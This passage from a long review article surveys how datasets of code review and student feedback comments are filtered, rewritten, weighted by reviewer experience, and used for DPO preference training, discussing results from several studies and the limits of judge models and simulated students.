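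The paper's own example seems to include one. A programmer adds a line that stores a product's current reference code in a variable called `$prev_ref`, just before the program overwrites that code with a new one from `$event->getRef()`. The three models wrote the following comments:

- Trained on everything: "What is the purpose of this line?" (information 1, relevance 1)
- Trained on what GPT-3.5 kept: "Please rename `$prev_ref` to `$previousRef`." (5 and 3)
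- Trained on what Llama 3 kept: "Why not use `$event->getRef()`?" (4 and 2)

The request to rename the variable is close to the reviewer's request for a different style of capitalisation. But a programmer who followed the suggestion about `$event->getRef()` would apparently store the new reference code in the variable meant for the old one. The raters gave it 4 out of 5 for information. The specific suggestion could have introduced a bug, whereas the unfiltered model's vague question would have taken up a few seconds of the programmer's time.

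### Sound comments with missing context

Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that cleaning the data doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is how researchers set up the task. Many of the comments that filters remove are ordinary and sensible parts of a conversation between programmers. Researchers who pair every comment with a short excerpt of code assume that the excerpt contains the reason for the comment and that a model ought to write every comment. The team sorted the 184 unsuitable pairs in their sample by what went wrong.

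| Problem | Pairs | Main kinds |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning is ambiguous | 25 | unclear wording (20), a reviewer unsure whether there is a problem (5) |
| The comment asks for no change | 98 | questions (56), remarks and acknowledgements (32), other comments on the proposal (9), chit-chat (1) |
| The comment depends on missing context | 61 | reason not visible in the excerpt (44), reference to other lines in the file (14), other (3) |

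A perfect filter for vague comments would remove the 123 pairs in the first two rows and leave the 61 in the third, whose share of the data would rise from 16% to 23%. The comments in those 61 pairs may be specific, actionable and true, so any filter that judges only wording would keep them, but they can still teach a model to make things up.

For example, Lu and colleagues list this comment as unsuitable for training: "The same code has been used a few times throughout this file." Suppose 100 code changes look alike in the excerpt given to the model. In 20 of them, the new code repeats code from elsewhere in the file, and the reviewer leaves this comment. All 20 comments are true, but the model's input doesn't include the rest of the file, so it cannot distinguish these 20 changes from the other 80. Its loss is lowest when it gives the comment a probability of 20% on all 100 changes.

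Under plain sampling, the model writes the comment about repeated code on about 20 of the 100 changes, without knowing which ones repeat code. On average, only four of those 20 do, so the comment is 20% accurate, compared with 100% in the training data. Changing the temperature affects how often the model writes the comment but does not make it more accurate, because the input lacks the information needed to tell which changes repeat code. For example, if the reviewers' other 80 comments all differ, the comment about repeated code is the most probable one. A system that always picks the most probable comment then writes it on all 100 changes and is right on 20 of them, which is still 20%.

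Centellas-Claros and colleagues write that a model trained on such pairs learns "to guess a review rather than to infer it from its input". They did not train a model to show this, but results from Tufano and colleagues are consistent with it. The systems Tufano and colleagues studied did poorly when a good comment depended on other parts of the program, for example when a reviewer wanted to move code elsewhere or to change which parts of the program could use a method.

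### Describing the problem to the filter

A filter that checks for missing context might remove these pairs too. Centellas-Claros and colleagues added their categories to Liu and colleagues' instructions and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, a newer small model. The table shows the results on the team's own 383 pairs, 52% of which were suitable, when the models were given only the comments.

| Filter and instructions | Pairs kept | Suitable share of those kept | Share of all suitable pairs kept |
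|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, definitions | 102 | 76% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5, definitions and criteria | 167 | 71% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5, with the categories added | 186 | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini, definitions | 45 | 87% | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini, definitions and criteria | 62 | 85% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini, with the categories added | 101 | 81% | 41% |

The categories describe reasons to reject a pair, but both models kept more pairs when given them. GPT-3.5 did worse with the categories because it kept more unsuitable pairs and hardly any more suitable ones. GPT-4o mini found more of the suitable pairs, although a slightly smaller share of the pairs it kept were suitable.

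Centellas-Claros and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 was the better filter, mainly because they compare F1 scores, which penalize losing a suitable pair as heavily as keeping an unsuitable one. The retraining experiment suggests that losing suitable pairs should count for less, since removing two thirds of the data at random did little damage. A strict filter that keeps 45 pairs, 87% of them suitable, might therefore be a good choice for training. On the full dataset it would leave roughly 14,000 pairs, though nobody has tested whether that is enough.

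The table does not show whether a filter can detect missing context, because a model has to read the code to know what is missing. When GPT-3.5 received both the code and the categories, 56% of the pairs it kept were suitable, only slightly more than the 52% before filtering. GPT-4o mini rejected more than 90% of the pairs, and 77% of those it kept were suitable. The researchers do not report which kinds of unsuitable pairs the models kept. Both models are much weaker than the best models of 2026, which might do better.

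### Supplying the context or staying silent

Instead of deleting such comments, researchers could give the model what the reviewer knew. Centellas-Claros and colleagues suggest adding the earlier discussion, related code from elsewhere, the project's conventions and its automated test results. Tufano and colleagues also call for more context. The full file might be enough for the 14 comments about other lines in the same file. The 44 comments whose reason is not visible in the excerpt are harder, because the reason could be anywhere, including in the reviewer's memory. Researchers could test directly whether more context helps by training two models on the same comments, one with the excerpt and one with the whole file, and counting the false statements each makes.

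Models will still be unable to write some comments, and in those cases Centellas-Claros and colleagues want them to be able to decline or ask for more information. A model cannot learn this from the training pairs alone, because every pair ends in a comment. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a separate version of their model to predict whether a change needs a comment, and it was right 74% of the time. But a change may well need a comment that the model cannot write.

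## Rewriting code review comments and weighting them by reviewer experience

When GPT-3.5 filtered the code review data, it removed almost two thirds of the valid comments along with the vague ones. To keep the valid comments, some researchers have used a language model to reword the comments, while others have left the wording unchanged and given more weight in training to comments by experienced reviewers. Both experiments started from the same 176,613 comments, the part of the CodeReviewer dataset that also records how the programmer revised the code after each comment.

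### How the rewriting works

*Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2025) presents CuRev, a rewritten dataset of code review comments. One open model, Llama-3.1-70B, did all the scoring and rewriting.

1. Llama read the code change and wrote what it considered a perfect comment. With that as a reference, it scored the reviewer's comment from 1 to 10 for relevance, clarity and conciseness, and labelled it civil or uncivil. Without the reference, it had tended to give everything a 9 or 10.
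2. The researchers dropped the 5,895 comments (3%) that scored below 4 for relevance, such as "This is gross" and "Same here etc :)". They reasoned that rewording cannot make an irrelevant comment relevant.
3. Llama reworded the other 170,718 comments, with instructions to make them clear, concise and civil without changing the message.

In one example, a reviewer swears that the function `list_free` does nothing, tells the programmer to use `list_delete`, and adds that `list_free` should not exist. The rewritten comment drops that last complaint, politely recommends `list_delete`, names the list, and explains that `list_free` does not delete the list's elements.

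Other rewrites change the message. One reviewer swears about the IDs in the code and then asks whether −1 or 0 should represent an invalid ID. Llama's version recommends 0 instead of asking, for consistency with "standard error handling conventions", a reason the reviewer never gave.

The rewriting may often have turned questions into requests. Llama labelled 62.6% of the original comments as asking for a specific action, and 90.2% of the rewritten ones. Ben Sghaier and colleagues count the increase as an improvement, but a question that becomes a request no longer has the same message. The size of the increase is uncertain. The shares add up to 100% for the original comments and 118% for the rewritten ones, so the researchers probably counted the two sets differently.

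### How many comments were rude or unclear

Llama labelled about 2,170 of the original comments (1.23%) uncivil. This is the best available figure for discouraging tone in the code review data, but the check on it was weak. Two of the researchers agreed with Llama on the civility of all 100 random comments they rated, but a sample of that size should contain only one or two uncivil comments.

If the figure is about right, a model that reproduced the proportions in its training data would write about one rude comment in 80. Decoding would probably lower that rate further, because the published examples of rudeness are all worded differently, which suggests that no single rude wording is common. Rudeness therefore seems a much smaller problem in this data than vagueness.

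It is harder to say how many comments were unclear. In a follow-up from July 2026, Ben Sghaier and colleagues called a comment low quality if it was uncivil or scored below 7 for clarity or conciseness. That applied to 77,824 of the 170,718 relevant comments (46%), but the share depends heavily on the choice of cutoff and model. A cutoff of 6 would have given 5%, and a cutoff of 8 would have given 72%. The rank correlation between Llama's scores and those of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, was 0.50 for clarity and 0.34 for conciseness.

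People who review code define clarity more concretely. In *Understanding Practitioners' Expectations on Clear Code Review Comments*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 people with code review experience, half of whom had spent at least ten years in their main job. They condensed the answers into three requirements for clear comments, and two researchers then checked 2,438 comments from the CodeReviewer dataset against them.

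| Requirement | What it means | Respondents who called it important | Comments that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The comment makes sense from the code change alone | 90% | 11.4% |
| Informativeness | It is clear what the reviewer wants and why | over 85% | 19.3% |
| Expression | It is concise, polite and about the code, not the person | 79% | 5.8% |

Overall, 28.8% of the comments failed at least one requirement. At most 5.8% were impolite, since the expression requirement also covers rambling and bad formatting. This is compatible with Llama's 1.23%.

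The most common failing, a missing reason, is also the hardest for rewriting to fix. Chen and colleagues cite the comment "please revert this change", which is polite and short but doesn't explain why. A rewriting model can't recover a reason the reviewer never wrote down, so any reason it adds is a guess. One reviewer told a programmer to move constants to the top of the class, "where they should be". Llama's rewrite gives "better organization" and conventional coding practices as reasons, which would fit almost any request to move code. The word "consistency" occurs more than 21,000 times in CuRev. A model trained on these comments may learn to attach a stock reason to everything it suggests.

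### Restoring variety

The rewritten comments also sound alike. In CuRev, 126,340 comments (74%) begin with "Consider". For the follow-up, Ben Sghaier and colleagues built a second dataset, CuRev+, which keeps the 92,894 better comments as the reviewers wrote them. Llama rewrote only the 77,824 low-quality ones, using ten randomly chosen good comments as style examples for each rewrite.

Only 10,797 comments in CuRev+ begin with "Consider", and more begin with "Can". The researchers also measured repetition with Self-BLEU, the average overlap between each comment and the rest of the dataset, which fell from 0.247 in CuRev to 0.143 in CuRev+. They give no Self-BLEU score for the original comments, so it is unclear how much of the reviewers' variety CuRev+ still loses.

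Keeping comments unchanged means that some vague ones remain. Among the comments that Llama scored as good is "Why was this change made?", the kind of question that Liu and colleagues had labelled noisy. In another, the reviewer asks a colleague to check a change again because it "Looks incorrect", without explaining why. Chen and colleagues use a very similar comment as their example of an uninformative one.

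Uniform wording might have an advantage. If a rewriting model gave the same wording to 77 comments that describe one bug in 77 different ways, the true comment would become the most probable output, which a low temperature favors. But rewriting would also merge differently worded versions of a shared misconception. Ben Sghaier and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of generated comments, so the net effect is unknown.

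### What the gains measure

To test CuRev as training data, Ben Sghaier and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on 15,000 original comments and another on the rewritten versions of the same comments. BLEU rose from 7.71 with the original comments to 11.26 with the rewritten ones, a gain of 46%. But they tested each model on 5,000 further comments from its own version of the data, so the model trained on rewritten comments was scored against rewritten references, which are easier to match.

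Stock phrases can inflate the BLEU-4 score. Suppose the reference is "Consider renaming the method to maintain consistency with the codebase" and the model writes "Consider removing the import to maintain consistency with the codebase". The suggested changes are completely different, but the model's comment scores 56 out of 100. Without the stock phrases, "rename this method" and "remove this import" share only one word and score 0.

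Ben Sghaier and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up that repeated words such as "Consider" may have inflated CuRev's score. However, the model trained on CuRev+ reached 11.05 with far less repetition, so these words cannot be the main cause. Rewritten references may also be easier to match because they often name variables and functions from the code change, which a model can copy from its input without having found the problem.

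More than half of the CuRev+ test comments are probably the reviewers' own words. Scoring the models on only those comments would make a fair comparison. The researchers published a single score for the whole test set, so readers can't tell how much of the 46% reflects better comments.

Another experiment avoids the problem by comparing the model's output with the programmer's actual revision of the code. The researchers gave DeepSeek-Coder, without fine-tuning, the code and a reviewer's comment and asked it to make the change. They scored the results with CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU that also compares code structure.

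| Comments given to the model | CodeBLEU | Exact matches out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 408 |
| CuRev | 0.44 | 445 |
| CuRev+ | 0.49 | 463 |

The improvement from 0.36 to 0.44 is the reported 22% gain. It is decent evidence that a model can act on the rewritten comments more easily, although exact matches stayed close to 2%. But the test evaluates the training comments, not the comments a model writes after training on them. Llama is also about ten times the size of DeepSeek-Coder and was given the code while rewriting, so it may have added details that the smaller model could not infer from a terse comment. A programmer who knew the project might have understood the original comment just as well as the rewrite, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues have not yet asked programmers.

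### Turning experience into a weight

Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, left the comments as they were and changed the loss. For every comment, they calculated the reviewer's share of the project's earlier work in two ways:

authoring share = commits by the reviewer / all commits

reviewing share = closed pull requests the reviewer commented on / all closed pull requests

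A commit is a recorded change to the code, and a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project. The researchers calculated both shares for the whole project, for the top-level folder that contains the file, and for the file's immediate folder. The loss then becomes

loss = −Σ w · log p(comment | work), where w = e^(1 + share)

In one of their examples, a reviewer who had made 33% of the commits in a folder warned that an empty value would crash the program. Based on authoring share, that comment has a weight of e^1.33, or 3.78. Another reviewer, with a share of zero, thought a full stop would look better than a semicolon in a message, and that comment has a weight of e^1, or 2.72. The warning therefore counts 1.39 times as much as the punctuation comment. Even a reviewer who had made every commit would count only 2.72 times as much as one who had made none.

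These corrections are mild. Of the 100 comments on similar reports, 30 were the same generic sentence. If newcomers wrote all 30 and people with a share of 33% wrote the rest, the model with the lowest weighted loss would produce that sentence 24% of the time instead of 30%. The effect would be smaller if experienced people had written some of the generic comments.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the CodeReviewer model with twelve versions of the weight. These used the authoring share, the reviewing share, their average or the larger of the two, each at the three folder levels. The researchers first removed comments by bots and comments that contained only replacement code. The code-only comments made up about 5% of the data and had previously taught a model to copy its input. (CuRev+ seems to have kept many of them, since 7,932 of its comments begin with "suggestion", the word that marks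 replacement code on GitHub.)

Two raters then judged each model's comments on 100 test changes without knowing which model had written them. After they reached good agreement, one rated the rest alone. They called a comment applicable if the programmer could improve the code by acting on it, and they could look things up in the project to decide. These ratings come closer to checking accuracy than those in Liu and colleagues' filtering study.

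| Comments out of 100 | Equal weights | Average of the 12 weighted models | Best of the 12 | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable | 42 | 47.8 | 54 | – |
| Suggest a solution | 27 | 31.6 | 42 | 87 |
| Give a reason | 8 | 12.5 | 18 | 68 |
| Name a functional fault | 7 | 11.0 | 16 | 35 |
| Ask a confused question | 7 | 3.4 | 2 | 3 |

Lin and colleagues highlight gains of 29% in applicable comments, 56% in suggestions and 129% in comments about functional faults. Each figure comes from a different model, the best of twelve on that measure. The averages are a better guide, and they also improve with weighting on every measure. BLEU-4 rose from 7.27 to between 7.29 and 7.60.

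However, all twelve comparisons use the same baseline, a single model trained with equal weights. If that training run turned out badly, every weighted model would look better than it is. Such mild weights seem unlikely to more than double the number of functional faults found, so some of the best results are probably luck. Training the equal-weight model five or ten times would show how much its results vary.

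An older version of the method provides better evidence that weighting works. Lin and colleagues repeated comments by reviewers with a share of at least 5% instead of changing the loss, and this gives those reviewers much more influence. The three models trained this way had lower BLEU-4 scores, between 6.71 and 7.11, but gave a reason in 16, 16 and 20 comments out of 100, compared with 8 for the ordinary model. In samples of 88 comments from the most and the least experienced reviewers, the experienced group also gave reasons more often, by 34 percentage points. The models apparently learned to give reasons from the reviewers whose comments they saw most.

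### Is experience a fair stand-in for quality?

The inexperienced reviewers in those samples had a share of zero on all six measures, while the experienced ones had reviewed at least 63% of their project's pull requests. Most reviewers fall between these extremes, so the comparison provides little evidence about them.

Findings from other research differ on which kind of experience matters. *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (2018) reports that reviewers with a lot of general reviewing experience did not write significantly more useful comments than useless ones. Experience with the particular file did help, and the reviewers who knew the file best wrote 160 useful comments and 126 useless ones. But Lin and colleagues cite a study of another open-source project, OpenDev, in which general coding experience mattered most and experience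 with the file made no significant difference. *Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?* (2025) describes the evidence on developers' experience as conflicting.

The formula also measures ownership of a project more than skill. An expert who joins a new project starts with a share of zero. Someone who made the only two commits in a small folder has an authoring share of 100% there and gets the highest possible weight. In a very large project, a person can review hundreds of changes and still have a small share.

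Experience also doesn't guarantee a good tone. Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025), in *The Landscape of Toxicity*, studied 2,828 GitHub projects and found that people who had written toxic comments before were more likely to do so again. Earlier work they review traced toxicity to both experienced contributors and newcomers. On the Linux kernel mailing list, inappropriate feedback from maintainers was among the top causes of incivility. Weighting by experience would give all of a rude maintainer's comments a high weight, and Lin and colleagues did not rate the tone of the generated comments.

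### What each method can damage

Rewriting assumes that the reviewer was right and only the wording was poor. If the reviewer was wrong, rewriting makes the false comment clear and courteous, so a student or programmer is more likely to believe it. Rewriting can also damage sound comments by turning a question into an instruction or inventing a reason. Weighting leaves every comment as the reviewer wrote it, so it cannot do this damage. But it can spread a highly weighted reviewer's mistakes and habits further, and vague comments by newcomers stay in the data at more than a third of the highest possible weight.

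Centellas-Claros and colleagues found that many comments depend on information outside the code excerpt, and neither method supplies that information. Llama had to guess at it when rewriting comments. Weighting could make the problem worse, because people who know a project well can comment on things the excerpt does not show. Lin and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method, although the higher number of applicable comments suggests that it did not outweigh the benefits.

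Researchers could also combine the two methods. A maintainer's rude but correct comment could keep its high weight while a model removed only the insult. Rewriting only the roughly 2,000 uncivil comments would leave almost all the data in the reviewers' own words, and a person could check that many rewrites against the originals.

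## Training on judgements of which comment is better

Rewriting and weighting change which comments a model imitates, but the model still learns only to imitate. In preference training, the model receives two comments on the same work, one marked as better, and learns to raise the probability of the better comment relative to the worse one. It can therefore learn to avoid a stock sentence even if people wrote it often, as long as someone judges the alternatives to be better.

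The result depends on who or what judges the comments. In one of the two main studies, GPT-4 scored comments on maths answers against a rubric. In the other, a language model played a student and revised an essay after each comment, and the comment that led to the best essay was ranked highest. In that second study, a model that imitated students' unfiltered comments got much lower ratings for teaching quality than GPT-4, yet the simulated student wrote better essays after its comments than after GPT-4's.

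### The DPO loss

Both studies use direct preference optimization (DPO). For a piece of work x and a pair of comments on it, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β log [p(better | x) / p₀(better | x)] − β log [p(worse | x) / p₀(worse | x)] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a comment, and p₀ is the probability that a reference model gives to it. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the same model from before preference training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers choose β, a positive number that controls how far the model moves from the reference. Each β-term is a score for one comment, which *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners* (2026), a paper on simulated programming students, calls an implicit reward.

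In the earlier example of 100 comments on similar reports, a model that imitates them gives the generic sentence a probability of 0.30 and each specific comment 0.02. Say a judge prefers one specific comment to the generic sentence. Before training, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If a training step raises the probability of the specific comment to 0.03 and lowers that of the generic sentence to 0.20, then with β = 0.5 the two terms are 0.5 × log 1.5 = 0.20 and 0.5 × log 0.67 = −0.20. Their difference is 0.41, σ(0.41) is 0.60, and the loss falls to 0.51.

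The generic sentence is still almost seven times as probable as the specific comment, so a system that always picks the most probable comment would still write the generic one. The loss measures movement away from the reference model, so it starts to fall long before the specific comment becomes the more probable of the two. A small β allows larger departures from the reference because the model has to move further to get the same reduction in loss. With β = 0.1, the same step would lower the loss only to 0.65.

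The formula can also give the same loss when both comments become less probable. Suppose the specific comment's probability halves to 0.01 while the generic one's drops to 0.067. The loss is again 0.51, but the lost probability has gone to other comments that nobody judged. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a variant, Cal-DPO, that adds a term to stop the preferred text from losing probability.

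### A rubric for maths comments

Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, used middle-school multiple-choice questions from the learning platform Eedi. Maths teachers had written a comment for each wrong option, so these comments, like those in the maths tutoring program, respond to errors that someone anticipated. The researchers kept 1,418 questions and trained on 850 of them, which had 2,550 teacher comments.

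Their rubric has five yes-or-no criteria:

- The comment is correct and relevant to the student's answer.
- It does not give away the right answer.
- It makes a suggestion that leads towards the right answer.
- It identifies the student's error.
- It has an encouraging tone.

The score is the share of criteria that the comment meets, except that an incorrect comment scores 0. GPT-4 rated the comments and explained each answer before giving it. In one example, a student had to write 36 hours as a fraction of a week and stopped at 18/84 instead of simplifying it to 3/14. The comment "It looks like you have simplified, but not fully" scored 0.6 because it contains no suggestion and no encouragement.

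By this standard, the teachers' comments averaged 0.73. GPT-4 judged 91% of them correct, but only 67% made a suggestion and 41% sounded encouraging. Scarlatos and colleagues note that the teachers wrote without these criteria in mind. The comments lost much of their score for bluntness, and a teacher who knew about the fifth criterion could meet it by starting every comment with "Good try".

### Building the pairs

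The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with seven billion parameters, on the teachers' comments. The result served as both the plain imitation model and the reference model for DPO, which used β = 0.5.

The researchers needed bad comments as well as good ones for the pairs, so they had two older OpenAI models write three more comments on each wrong answer. They withheld the worked solution from the models so that more of the comments would be wrong. GPT-4 then scored about 10,000 comments from the training questions. Four comments on the same answer form six possible pairs. In each pair, the comment with the higher score counted as better, and the researchers dropped ties.

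They built a second kind of pair without any ratings. The better comment was a teacher's comment on one wrong answer, and the worse was either a teacher's comment on one of the other two wrong answers to the same question or a comment from a different question. Comments on the same question often mention the same numbers and sound alike, so a model can tell them apart only by working out what the student did. These pairs could teach the model when a remark applies, which Insta-Reviewer and the grammar systems often failed to learn.

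| | Teachers | Llama 2, prompted | Llama 2, fine-tuned | DPO, rated pairs | DPO, rated and mismatched pairs | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91% | 63% | 65% | 70% | 77% | 95% |
| Keeps the answer back | 98% | 63% | 98% | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| Makes a suggestion | 67% | 74% | 49% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Identifies the error | 82% | 43% | 68% | 82% | 86% | 93% |
| Encouraging tone | 41% | 100% | 19% | 66% | 57% | 100% |
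| Average score | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

Plain fine-tuning scored no better than prompting, and it made the teachers' omissions more common. Encouragement fell from 41% of comments to 19%, and suggestions from 67% to 49%. The system always chose the most probable next word, so if most teachers began without encouragement, most of the model's comments would too. Scarlatos and colleagues describe its comments as short and blunt. One question asked how many marbles Erica had compared with Rebecca if they shared them in the ratio 1/4 to 6/8, and the student answered "twice as many". The fine-tuned model's comment was "I think you have simplified the second fraction incorrectly", which was wrong and general enough to fit many questions about fractions. The comment from the model trained on both kinds of pairs included a guess that the student had divided 8 by 4 and a suggestion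 to simplify 6/8 before comparing.

DPO raised the average score from 0.49 to 0.71, close to the teachers' 0.73, but the model's and the teachers' comments had different faults. About 9% of the teachers' comments were incorrect, compared with 23% of the DPO model's. The DPO model's correct comments met 4.6 of the five criteria on average, while the teachers' correct comments met 4.0. A student would probably prefer the teacher's comment, because a friendly tone does little to make up for a wrong diagnosis.

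### GPT-4 as judge of the maths comments

A judge model is a language model that scores texts in place of a human rater. To check GPT-4 in this role, a person rated 80 of the comments without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4's ratings matched the person's on 80% of the individual criteria, and the final scores correlated at 0.58. But according to the human rater, 22% of the comments that GPT-4 marked as correct were wrong, and 42% of the comments it marked as identifying the error did not identify it.

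GPT-4 tended to accept a comment that sounded convincing, especially if checking it required a calculation. In one case, a shop took 20% off a jacket and a loyalty card took off a further 10%, and the student gave the total reduction as 8%. The comment said, "I think you have added the two discounts together". Adding them gives 30%, not 8%, but GPT-4 marked the comment as correct.

GPT-4 both chose the rated pairs and scored the finished models, so part of the improvement may come from learning to write comments that GPT-4 rates highly. This concern applies less to the mismatched pairs, which were made without GPT-4, and adding them raised correctness by seven points. GPT-4's own score of 0.94 is the least trustworthy because GPT-4 was rating its own comments. Scarlatos and colleagues also observed that it often avoided mistakes by not saying clearly what the student had done wrong.

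### Judging a comment by the revised essay

In *Closing the Loop*, Nair, Tan and colleagues (2024) present PROF, a method that selects whichever comment leads to the better revision. Their aim was to avoid having to define a good comment.

The essays were letters to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors about the minimum wage and a proposed tax or ban on automation, written by students in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. Three other students reviewed each essay by answering six guiding questions, and the author then revised it. The researchers used 291 essays with 873 peer comments for training and another 72 essays for testing.

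The comments were unfiltered, and at least some must have been wrong, because reviewers contradicted each other. On one essay, a reviewer wrote that the author had not cited the sources correctly, while another wrote that the citations were proper. One reviewer thought the essay should have explained what a non-binding minimum wage is, and another found nothing missing.

Fine-tuning Llama 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, on these comments produced the imitation model. PROF then improved it in rounds:

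1. The model wrote five different comments on each essay.
2. A simulated student revised the essay once for each comment. This was another copy of Llama 3, which the researchers had fine-tuned on the real students' drafts, comments and revisions.
3. GPT-4 scored the five revised essays with the course's grading rubric.
4. The comments behind the best and the worst revision formed a pair for DPO, with β = 0.1.

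The updated model then wrote new comments for the next round. Nair and colleagues ran three rounds with the simulated student at each of three temperatures, which gave nine versions of PROF. For the main test they used a second simulated student based on GPT-3.5, so that a model could not do well just by exploiting quirks of the first.

GPT-4 also rated the teaching quality of the comments themselves, based on how well they answered the guiding questions, led students to improve the essay without spelling out the changes, addressed errors and misconceptions, and encouraged curiosity. All scores in the table are out of 100, and the scores for revised essays are averaged over three temperature settings for the simulated student.

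| Source of the comments | Teaching quality | Essays revised by the GPT-3.5 student | Essays revised by the Llama 3 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 63.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 72.3 | 76.8 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 72.5 | 77.0 | 76.6 |
| PROF, best version on each measure | 72.4 | 80.0 | 76.3 |
| PROF, average of nine versions | 69.5 | 78.9 | 75.4 |

PROF's best scores for teaching (72.4) and for revision in the main test (80.0) came from different versions. The version with the best revision score scored 70.6 for teaching. The version with the best teaching score led to essays averaging 79.4, the same as the imitation model.

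Only two of PROF's nine versions beat the imitation model in the main test, and the nine did slightly worse than it on average. With the Llama 3 student, which was used in training, eight of the nine beat the imitation model. Most of what PROF learned about producing better revisions seems to have been specific to that simulated student. Its clearest gain was in teaching quality, which it was not trained to improve.

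### What counts as a low-quality comment

The imitation model's teaching score was more than nine points below GPT-4's, and by that measure it had learned from poor material. But in the main test, essays revised after its comments scored 2.4 points higher than those revised after GPT-4's.

Nair and colleagues suggest that the imitation model's comments were more explicit about what to change. An explicit comment scores lower for active learning but is easy to carry out. One comment in their paper tells the author to explain that a binding minimum wage creates a surplus of labour, because more people want to work while employers want fewer workers. GPT-4 gave it 3 out of 5 for active learning, partly because it sometimes supplied corrections instead of prompting the author to find the gaps. A student could copy the explanation into the essay and gain marks even without understanding it.

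Whether such an explicit comment is low quality depends on its purpose. It is good if the goal is a better letter, but weaker if the goal is for the student to learn to find the gap alone. The Auckland programming hints involved the same choice. A filter that removed explicit comments as bad teaching would remove some of the most actionable ones. False comments and comments that fit any essay should help with neither goal.

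Explicitness is probably not the whole explanation. The imitation model fell furthest behind GPT-4, by almost 14 points, in addressing errors and misconceptions, where explicit comments should do well. The conflict between the two measures also depends on which simulated student revises the essays. With the Llama 3 student, GPT-4's comments led to the best essays on average and the imitation model's led to worse essays than either prompted model's did, which matches the order of the teaching scores. Nair and colleagues consider the GPT-3.5 student more realistic because the quality of its revisions was closer to that of real students. That is a reason to give its results more weight, but the ranking is weak evidence about people because it reverses with the choice of simulator.

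### How far to trust the two measures

Two annotators rated 21 of the peer reviews for teaching quality, and Nair and colleagues compared these ratings with GPT-4's. The overall scores correlated at 0.40. The correlation was 0.71 for addressing errors and misconceptions but only 0.20 for encouraging curiosity with a positive tone. With so few reviews, the true overall correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.7. Students wrote all the comments in this comparison, so it doesn't directly show how well GPT-4 rates comments by language models.

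The essay scores have a similar problem. Nair and colleagues call GPT-4's grading reliable because its mean squared error against the instructors' scores was 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1. The square root is 0.29, so a typical error was about 29 points out of 100, roughly twelve times the gap between the imitation model and GPT-4. Random errors partly cancel out over 72 essays and repeated runs, but a consistent bias toward one kind of revision would not.

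The simulated students also behaved differently from real ones. For ten essays, an annotator counted the suggested changes each reviser made and the substantial changes that nobody had suggested.

| Reviser | Suggested changes carried out | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Real students | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 student, three temperatures | 1.6 to 1.9 | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Llama 3 student, three temperatures | 1.1 to 3.6 | 1.3 to 4.1 |

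The GPT-3.5 student carried out fewer than half as many suggestions as the real students. If a reviser acts on only one or two points, a comment with one easily copied sentence may do as well as one with five good suggestions.

PROF seems to have adapted to these habits. When the simulated student ran at a low temperature and made few edits, the model learned to offer more ready-made solutions and to focus on single passages. Nair and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage, because developers could tailor comments to different kinds of student. But it also means errors in the simulation become errors in the comments. More realistic simulators might help. *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners* describes training simulators on real students' programming work, first by imitation and then with DPO.

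Ratings from newer judge models still do not reliably predict the effect of feedback. *FeedEval* (2026), a study of filters for essay feedback, found that training on comments GPT-5.1 had rated highly did not consistently lead to better simulated revisions than training on comments it had rated poorly.

### Preferences from people

Human judges avoid some of these problems. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025), in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, collected preferences from teaching assistants as they graded homework in a university probability course. Over two terms with about 300 students each, the assistants saw two suggested comments on each answer, one from the researchers' model and one from GPT-4o. They could pick one, edit it or write their own. A comment that an assistant edited or wrote counted as better than both suggestions. After each assignment, the researchers trained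 their model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on the new preference pairs.

The first version had only imitated comments from earlier terms, and assistants chose it less often than GPT-4o (12.5% against 16.3%). After preference training, they chose the DPO model more often than GPT-4o, at 29.7% against 21.1% on the next assignment and 27.5% against 13.8% on the last one. The problems and graders changed between assignments, so these figures alone are weak evidence that preference training helped. But in a blind test, ten current and former members of the course staff also preferred the DPO model's comments to GPT-4o's, by 56.8% to 40.2%. They rated the DPO model's comments more insightful than the imitation model's, at 3.13 against 2.82 out of 5.

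This is the best evidence in these studies that preference training improves on imitation, because the people who judged the comments were the kind of people who would otherwise write them. But the method relied heavily on comments that busy people wrote while grading. Except on one assignment with technical faults, the assistants wrote their own comment between 49% and 71% of the time. Each such comment produced two pairs, so most of the training pairs ranked an assistant's own words above a generated comment. Woodrow and colleagues also did not measure whether students learned more from the resulting feedback.

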